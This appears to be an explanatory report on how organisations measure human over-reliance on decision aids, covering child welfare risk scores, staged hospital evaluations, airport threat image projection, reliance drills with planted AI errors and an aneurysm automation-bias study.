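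In interviews, people may not know or may not admit why they followed an aid. Recordings of real decisions partly avoid this problem. In the cockpit experiment described at the beginning, pilots denied that they would do what they had just done. Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, therefore analysed transcripts of 41 meetings in Douglas County, Colorado, where teams discussed 207 reports of possible maltreatment. For a randomly chosen subset of the reports, the team could look at a risk score from 1 to 20 after its first discussion.

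When a score matched their view, the teams took it as confirmation and never questioned it. They found scores in the middle of the scale useless. When a score differed from their view, they usually explained it away, for example by saying that the software gave too much weight to a family's history. In one meeting, a worker guessed that the score would be 8, saw that it was 15, and said she would stick with 8. Eiermann and colleagues found only two cases in which a score changed the decision. In both, a high score led the team to look again at a report it had meant to close.

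The transcripts show that when a decision matched the score, the team had normally reached it first, so the match was not deference. An agreement rate cannot show this. In the two cases where the decision changed, the researchers do not know whether the first or the second decision was better, so the changes cannot be counted as errors of over-reliance. The workers also knew that researchers were recording them, and the software was new, so they might defend their own judgement less when nobody is recording them or after some years of use.

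### Habits, office rules and rare failures

Some effects take longer to appear than most trials last. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that Allegheny's workers could correct wrong scores partly because many had learned the job before the software existed. Workers hired later might never learn to read the raw records. The county could test this by comparing how the two groups respond to wrong scores, but the newer workers would also have less experience. A fairer comparison would match workers by years in the job, using older records for those who started earlier. It would also require another software fault, or investigators would have to plant wrong scores.

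Experience does not necessarily make people trust an aid more. When Kawakami and colleagues visited Allegheny County, the software had been in use for about five years and was still a source of tension for many workers. A trial during the first month would have measured how people respond to a new tool, which may not predict how they treat one that has frustrated them for years.

Workarounds can mislead even an investigator with complete records. In Douglas County, the software calculated scores once a day, so reports that arrived after 5 pm had none, and teams sometimes guessed what the score would have been. An analysis by assignment would count these reports as aided, although nobody had seen a score. The PRAIM researchers learned why radiologists were switching software only by asking them.

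Office rules can influence decisions as much as the aid's advice does. One team in Douglas County worried that a supervisor would overturn its decision to close a report "because of the score". *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023) describes staff in Wisconsin using algorithms under pressure from legislation and their own organisation. A laboratory trial could imitate such a rule by making participants ask permission to override the aid, but investigators would first have to know the rule exists.

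Records can also capture failures that are too rare for a trial and too dangerous to introduce deliberately in real cases. The Allegheny data contain 10,946 reports from the period with the software, of which 41 (0.4%) had wrong flags. A trial with 500 reports would have contained about two. An ethics committee would probably not let researchers hide the risk to hundreds of children to see whether workers noticed. The fault did this by accident. Researchers could study it only because the county had kept both the scores shown on the screen and the data needed to recalculate them, and was willing to make the mistake public.

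## How to combine laboratory trials, planted errors and workplace data

An organisation can study how its staff respond to wrong advice without relying on a software fault like the one in Allegheny County. It can run several kinds of study in order, each producing a figure that the next one needs.

### From the laboratory to monitoring

A hospital that wants to introduce a decision aid could go through five stages. The results here are invented:

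| Stage | Result |
|---|---|
| Laboratory trial | Right advice cuts errors from 10% to 5%, and wrong advice raises them from 20% to 40% |
| Silent mode | 30 wrong outputs in 1,000 local cases, a failure rate of 3% |
| Live pilot | Five doctors open the aid in half of their 1,000 cases |
| Workplace trial | Errors fall by 1.7 percentage points (95% interval 1.1 to 2.3) |
| Monitoring | Reviewers check 100 random cases a month for wrong outputs |

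After the first two stages, the hospital can predict the net effect. If its staff respond as people did in the laboratory, errors will fall by 0.97 × 5 − 0.03 × 20 = 4.25 points. The failure rate could be anywhere from about 2.1% to 4.3%, which gives predictions from 4.5 down to 3.9 points. The pilot could change the prediction more. If it shows that doctors open the aid in only half of the cases, and those cases are typical, the prediction halves to about 2.1 points, which is inside the interval from the workplace trial.

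This agreement does not confirm the laboratory figure for harm. Even if the hospital knew that right advice prevented exactly 2.5 errors per 100 cases, the trial's interval would still allow wrong advice to add anywhere from 4 to 44 errors per 100 wrong-advice cases. A silent-mode control group would narrow this range, but reviewers would have to find the wrong outputs among some 36,000 cases. Planted errors take less work because investigators already know where they are.

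The laboratory trial comes first because its errors cannot hurt anyone. A silent run, in which the aid processes real cases but staff do not see its output, then shows which mistakes the aid makes on local cases, so a small laboratory trial is worth repeating with those mistakes. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* describes a silent run in Britain's National Health Service, which the organisation could approve as a service evaluation because it did not change anyone's work. For the same reason, a silent run cannot show how radiologists would respond to the output.

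A pilot of 1,000 cases can reveal practical faults, such as the slow software that delayed alerts at Penda's clinics, but it contains only about 30 wrong outputs, too few to measure over-reliance precisely. If people err in 40% of those 30 cases, the 95% interval runs from about 22% to 58%. The pilot also cannot establish safety, because even if no serious harm occurs in 1,000 cases, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 per 1,000. *Agentic AI workflows in anatomic pathology* therefore recommends that a pilot require explicit human approval, limit what the system may do, and have a tested fallback.

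For monitoring, the hospital needs an alarm threshold. If reviewers raise an alarm whenever they find eight or more wrong outputs among the 100 cases, they will raise a false alarm in about 1% of months while the failure rate is 3%. If the failure rate rises to 10%, they have a 79% chance of noticing in any one month. The hospital should also consider repeating the earlier stages when it introduces a new model, interface or set of instructions.

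### Guidance for early live studies

DECIDE-AI is a reporting guideline for the first live studies of AI decision aids in medicine. It focuses on clinical usefulness, safety, human factors and preparation for larger trials. According to *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence in Medicine*, Vasey and colleagues developed it with 151 experts and 20 stakeholder groups. Its checklist, as described in *AI for glaucoma, Are we reporting well?*, has 17 items specific to AI and 10 general ones. For example, investigators should describe the intended users, how the aid will fit into patient care, and current practice without it.

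These items help a reader judge whether a pilot's setting resembles another hospital. But a reporting guideline doesn't determine which design investigators choose, so a study could report its methods perfectly and still have no unaided control.

Newer reviews still recommend DECIDE-AI for this stage. *Artificial Intelligence, Multi-Omics, and Multimodal Integration in Precision Radiotherapy* pairs it with SPIRIT-AI for trial protocols and CONSORT-AI for reports of finished trials. CONSORT-AI covers the analysis of error cases, where over-reliance would show up. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, however, cites a 2026 review by Tikhomirov and colleagues that found no formal guidance for silent evaluation and wide variation in what researchers call it.

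The sequence in *Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation* resembles the one above but starts with two rounds of testing the model on existing data and leaves the study of clinicians' behaviour until after the silent run. This order makes sense for checking the software, but a hospital that follows it may discover late that its staff cannot recognise the aid's mistakes.

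### Fictional threats in airport screening

Airports have long planted test cases in screeners' everyday work. Threat image projection inserts a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb into the image of a passenger's real bag. When the screener presses a button to report a threat, the system immediately shows whether the threat was planted. If it was, the screener examines the bag again without the inserted image.

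In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed about 1.2 million of these tests, taken by 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. Fictional threats appeared in 2.9% of images, and screeners knew the system was recording their performance. To check the tests' validity, the researchers compared the results with those of 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items through security.

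Screeners who found more fictional threats also found more real items in covert tests. Each additional standard deviation in a screener's hit rate for fictional threats was associated with 1.46 times the odds of passing a covert test. (The paper's text gives 1.48, but 1.46 matches the coefficient in its table.) If an average screener finds 79% of the smuggled items, as in the covert tests overall, a screener one standard deviation better would find about 85%. But the hit rate for fictional threats was higher than 79%, so it overstates how many real ones screeners would catch.

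Measuring individual screeners' performance reliably takes many tests. Reliability is the share of the differences between people's scores that reflects real differences rather than chance. Scores reached a reliability of 0.7, which is enough for a first indication, after about 100 tests per screener. Reaching 0.9, which would be preferable if a low score has consequences, required between 357 and 728 tests per screener in half a year.

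It is less clear whether planted threats make screeners better at finding threats. They should reduce the prevalence effect, because screeners see threats more often. The hit rate rose over the four years, but Buser and colleagues could not separate greater skill from familiarity with the images. The average screener took 345 tests every half-year, and each of the two image libraries held roughly 250 threat items, shown from four angles. A screener who stayed all four years would have seen a typical item four or five times. The airport also had no comparison group that worked without planted threats.

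Immediate feedback may create a new risk. A screener who reports a threat and learns that it is not a test may assume that the bag is safe, when in fact the threat could be real. Buser and colleagues recommend frequent covert tests partly for this reason.

The tests measure how well people find threats, not how much they rely on software, and the machines in the study had no automated explosives detection. To measure omission errors with an aid that marks suspicious items, an investigator would have to plant a threat and suppress the mark. To measure commission errors, she would have to mark something harmless. She would also need a control condition in which people work without the aid.

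*Test and Evaluation Plan for Threat Image Projection with the CTX 5000* (Cormier and Fobes, 1996), an American plan, came closer to this. It proposed inserting fictional threats at three airports where scanners searched for explosives automatically and screeners judged each alarm. A screener who dismisses a correct alarm is under-relying on the scanner, so even this arrangement would provide little evidence of over-reliance.

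Collecting the results can also go wrong. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, reported in 2016 that airports had not sent complete results to the national database because software was incompatible and results did not upload automatically. It also reported that year that the security agency considered the pass rates from one of its covert-testing programmes unreliable. Covert tests are therefore a useful check on planted images only if someone verifies the covert-test results.

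### Whether people learn to spot the tests

If screeners recognise fictional threats because they look fake, a high hit rate is weak evidence that they would detect real ones. For *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) asked 51 screeners to rate 600 test images from an airport. The screeners considered 34% of the images unrealistic in some way. In some, the threat seemed to pass through another object or lay at an odd angle. In others, it was somewhere no terrorist would put it, such as on top of a small purse. The problem affected 65% of images with loose items in a tray but only 8% of those with a bag or suitcase.

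In *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025) then had 83 other screeners search the same images. Threats at an odd angle were easier to find, but those that seemed to pass through objects were not. The researchers estimate that without the odd angles, screeners at the airport would have missed 12.8% of fictional threats instead of 11.7%. This estimate is approximate because it comes from a statistical model of existing images rather than from randomly assigned angles.

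Leaving out simple bags had a much larger effect, lowering the hit rate by about 10 points. The main problem with the tests at this airport was therefore that many were too easy, rather than that screeners could recognise them. This may not be true of other planted errors, because a language model instructed to mislead may write differently from one that is simply wrong.

### Reliance drills

Hunter, Moulange and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills*, propose using planted errors to test reliance on AI. In a reliance drill, investigators secretly worsen the AI's advice and record whether the user rejects it. They can edit the advice by hand or instruct a language model to give a wrong answer with a convincing explanation. Hunter and colleagues compare these drills to the fake scam e-mails that companies send to test their employees.

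Investigators first decide what kind of mistake to plant and assess the risks. They then run the drill, check for unintended harm, and help people who relied on the AI too much, starting with a simple warning. In the main example, doctors use AI to draft e-mails to patients, and about one draft in a thousand contains a small but important medical error. The system prevents doctors from sending e-mails during a drill, but a doctor who needs to reply urgently can suspend the drill.

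Hunter and colleagues define over-reliance as following AI advice on a problem that the user would solve better alone. A drill shows whether a doctor followed the advice, but not how well she would have done without it. This may not matter much for the e-mails, because a doctor would rarely make the planted error on her own. It matters a great deal for a difficult diagnosis, where investigators would need other doctors to assess the same case unaided.

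A drill also cannot distinguish a careful doctor from one who rejects all the AI's advice. Hunter and colleagues recognise that drills could cause under-reliance and suggest explaining afterwards that the AI is often useful. Investigators should also record how often people reject good advice before and after drills begin. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that people's early experience with a system strongly shapes how they use it later, so drills in the first weeks could have an especially large effect.

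At one draft in a thousand, drills would reveal little about individuals. A doctor who sends 50 e-mails a day on 220 days a year would have about 11 drills a year. Buser and colleagues found that this formula describes the airport data well:

reliability of n tests = n × r / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

where r is the reliability of a single test. If 100 tests give 0.7, then r is about 0.023, and 11 tests give only 0.2. The airport figure may not apply to doctors, but it suggests that a hospital should not discipline anyone over a year's drills. With 200 doctors, however, it would have 2,200 results. If doctors accepted 30% of the planted errors, the 95% interval for the whole group would run from about 27% to 33%, even with a correlation of 0.2 between the same doctor's results.

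Several safeguards follow from the proposal and from the experience of airports:

- The system must stop a wrong decision before it takes effect, without relying on an investigator to notice. In the example, doctors would accept 660 planted errors a year. If the block failed once in a hundred times, six or seven patients would receive wrong medical information.
- Staff should agree to the drills in advance and know that they happen, though not when. An ethics committee should decide whether patients must consent as well.
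- Planted errors must be rare compared with the aid's own. If an aid fails in 2% of cases, planting errors in another 0.1% hardly changes what people experience. Planting them at the airport's rate of 2.9% would more than double the failure rate, which could change how much people check.
- Investigators should debrief staff and watch for stress, lower morale and the use of unmonitored AI tools to avoid the drills.
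- Some work is too dangerous for live drills. Hunter and colleagues give nuclear command as an example and would run drills there only in a separate training environment.

Staff may also check more carefully while drills are running. If so, a month of drills would understate over-reliance during the rest of the year, whereas permanent drills would make the extra care part of normal work. Investigators can check whether staff recognise drills by asking them, after some real and some planted cases, whether they suspected one.

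Hunter and colleagues outline a trial with at least 150 medical students but present no results. One group would answer 50 to 100 questions alone, another would have AI advice, and a third would have the same advice plus one or two drills with feedback. Suppose the AI is wrong on five questions and students without drills follow its advice on 40% of those. With 50 students per group and the same correlation of 0.2, the trial would have an 80% chance of detecting a fall to about 24%, but it could easily miss a fall to 30%.

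### From the aneurysm study to routine scans

When a hospital cannot run drills, it may have to adjust a laboratory result to its own conditions. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (Kim, Schramm and colleagues, 2025) provides enough data to show how. Nine radiologists searched 20 scans of the brain's arteries for aneurysms, bulges that can burst. They read every scan with and without AI marks, at least four weeks apart. No errors were planted, but the software had marked at least one harmless structure as an aneurysm in 10 of the 20 scans.

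Three readers at each level of experience judged the ten falsely marked places, giving 30 readings per group. "Unremarkable" means the reader chose "certainly not present", the lowest of four ratings. "Follow-up" means another MRI scan or an X-ray of the arteries.

| Readers | Unremarkable without AI | Unremarkable with AI | Follow-ups without AI | Follow-ups with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 19 (63.3%) | 7 (23.3%) | 10 | 22 |
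| Moderately experienced | 18 (60.0%) | 14 (46.7%) | 11 | 12 |
| Very experienced | 19 (63.3%) | 19 (63.3%) | 11 | 9 |

False marks cost inexperienced readers 40 percentage points of their "unremarkable" ratings. If 5% of scans at work have a false mark, the number of additional suspicious readings is

1,000 × 0.05 × 0.40 = 20 per 1,000 scans

The number is about 7 for moderately experienced readers and 0 for very experienced readers. Using the test set's 50% instead would give a prediction of 200 for the inexperienced readers, ten times as many.

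"Suspicious" is a broad term here because it includes the rating "likely not present". But inexperienced readers seem to have ordered a follow-up almost every time they chose a rating above the lowest. Without AI, they had 11 such readings and ordered 10 follow-ups; with AI, they had 23 and ordered 22. The 20 additional suspicious readings would therefore mean about 20 additional follow-ups.

Both estimates are based on little data. Even if every change went in the same direction and the 30 readings were independent, the 95% interval for the 40-point estimate would be about 22 to 58 points, or 11 to 29 readings per 1,000 scans. The estimate of zero for very experienced readers is also uncertain. If four of their ratings rose and four fell, the interval would extend to 18 points, or 9 readings per 1,000 scans.

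The calculation also assumes that readers respond to a false mark in the same way when false marks are rarer. Kim and colleagues estimate that 16.2% of scans in practice would have one, so the table varies both figures for inexperienced readers:

| "Unremarkable" ratings lost after a false mark | 5% of scans falsely marked | 16.2% of scans falsely marked |
|---|---|---|
| 20 points | 10 per 1,000 | 32 per 1,000 |
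| 40 points, as measured | 20 per 1,000 | 65 per 1,000 |
| 63 points, the most possible | 32 per 1,000 | 103 per 1,000 |

There are reasons to expect a change in either direction. False marks would be rarer per scan at work, but a given mark would more often be false. In the test, half of the marked scans had a false mark. With aneurysms in 2% of patients and software that finds 91.2% of them, 1,000 routine scans would include about 18 correctly marked ones. Even at the 5% rate, 50 of the 68 marked scans would then be false alarms, and readers who noticed this might trust the marks less. (At 16.2%, about 10% of marks would be correct. The paper's 11.3% is the ratio of correct marks to false ones.)

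However, two of the radiologists said that fear of legal consequences would compel them to follow up a mark they doubted. If this lowered very experienced readers' rate of "unremarkable" ratings by 10 percentage points at work, they would rate 5 more scans per 1,000 as suspicious at the 5% rate and 16 more at the higher one.

A hospital would also have to weigh these readings against the benefit. With AI, inexperienced readers found all the patients with aneurysms instead of 69%. For the 18 correctly marked patients per 1,000 scans, this means finding five or six more aneurysms. The study did not test what happens when the software misses an aneurysm. Many readers assumed that this would rarely happen, which is a reason to test it. The software would leave roughly two aneurysms unmarked per 1,000 scans. If readers overlooked both, they would miss about one that they would have found without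 AI.

### Questions to ask of a published figure

| Question | Answer for the aneurysm study |
|---|---|
| What did the investigators count, and out of how many? | "Unremarkable" ratings, out of 30 readings of falsely marked places per group |
| How did people do without the aid? | The same readers judged the same places unaided |
| How certain are the right answers? | Two senior specialists agreed on every scan, but the reference examination was available for only one |
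| Did the aid fail as often as it does at work? | No, in 50% of scans, against an estimated 16.2% |
| Which errors did the study leave out? | Aneurysms that the software did not mark |
| Are the participants like the people at work? | Three per level of experience, which is too few to represent each level |
| What had people learned about the aid beforehand? | They saw five correct examples, which the investigators chose partly to build trust |
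| What differs at work? | More time pressure, legal risk and possibly a colleague who checks the report |
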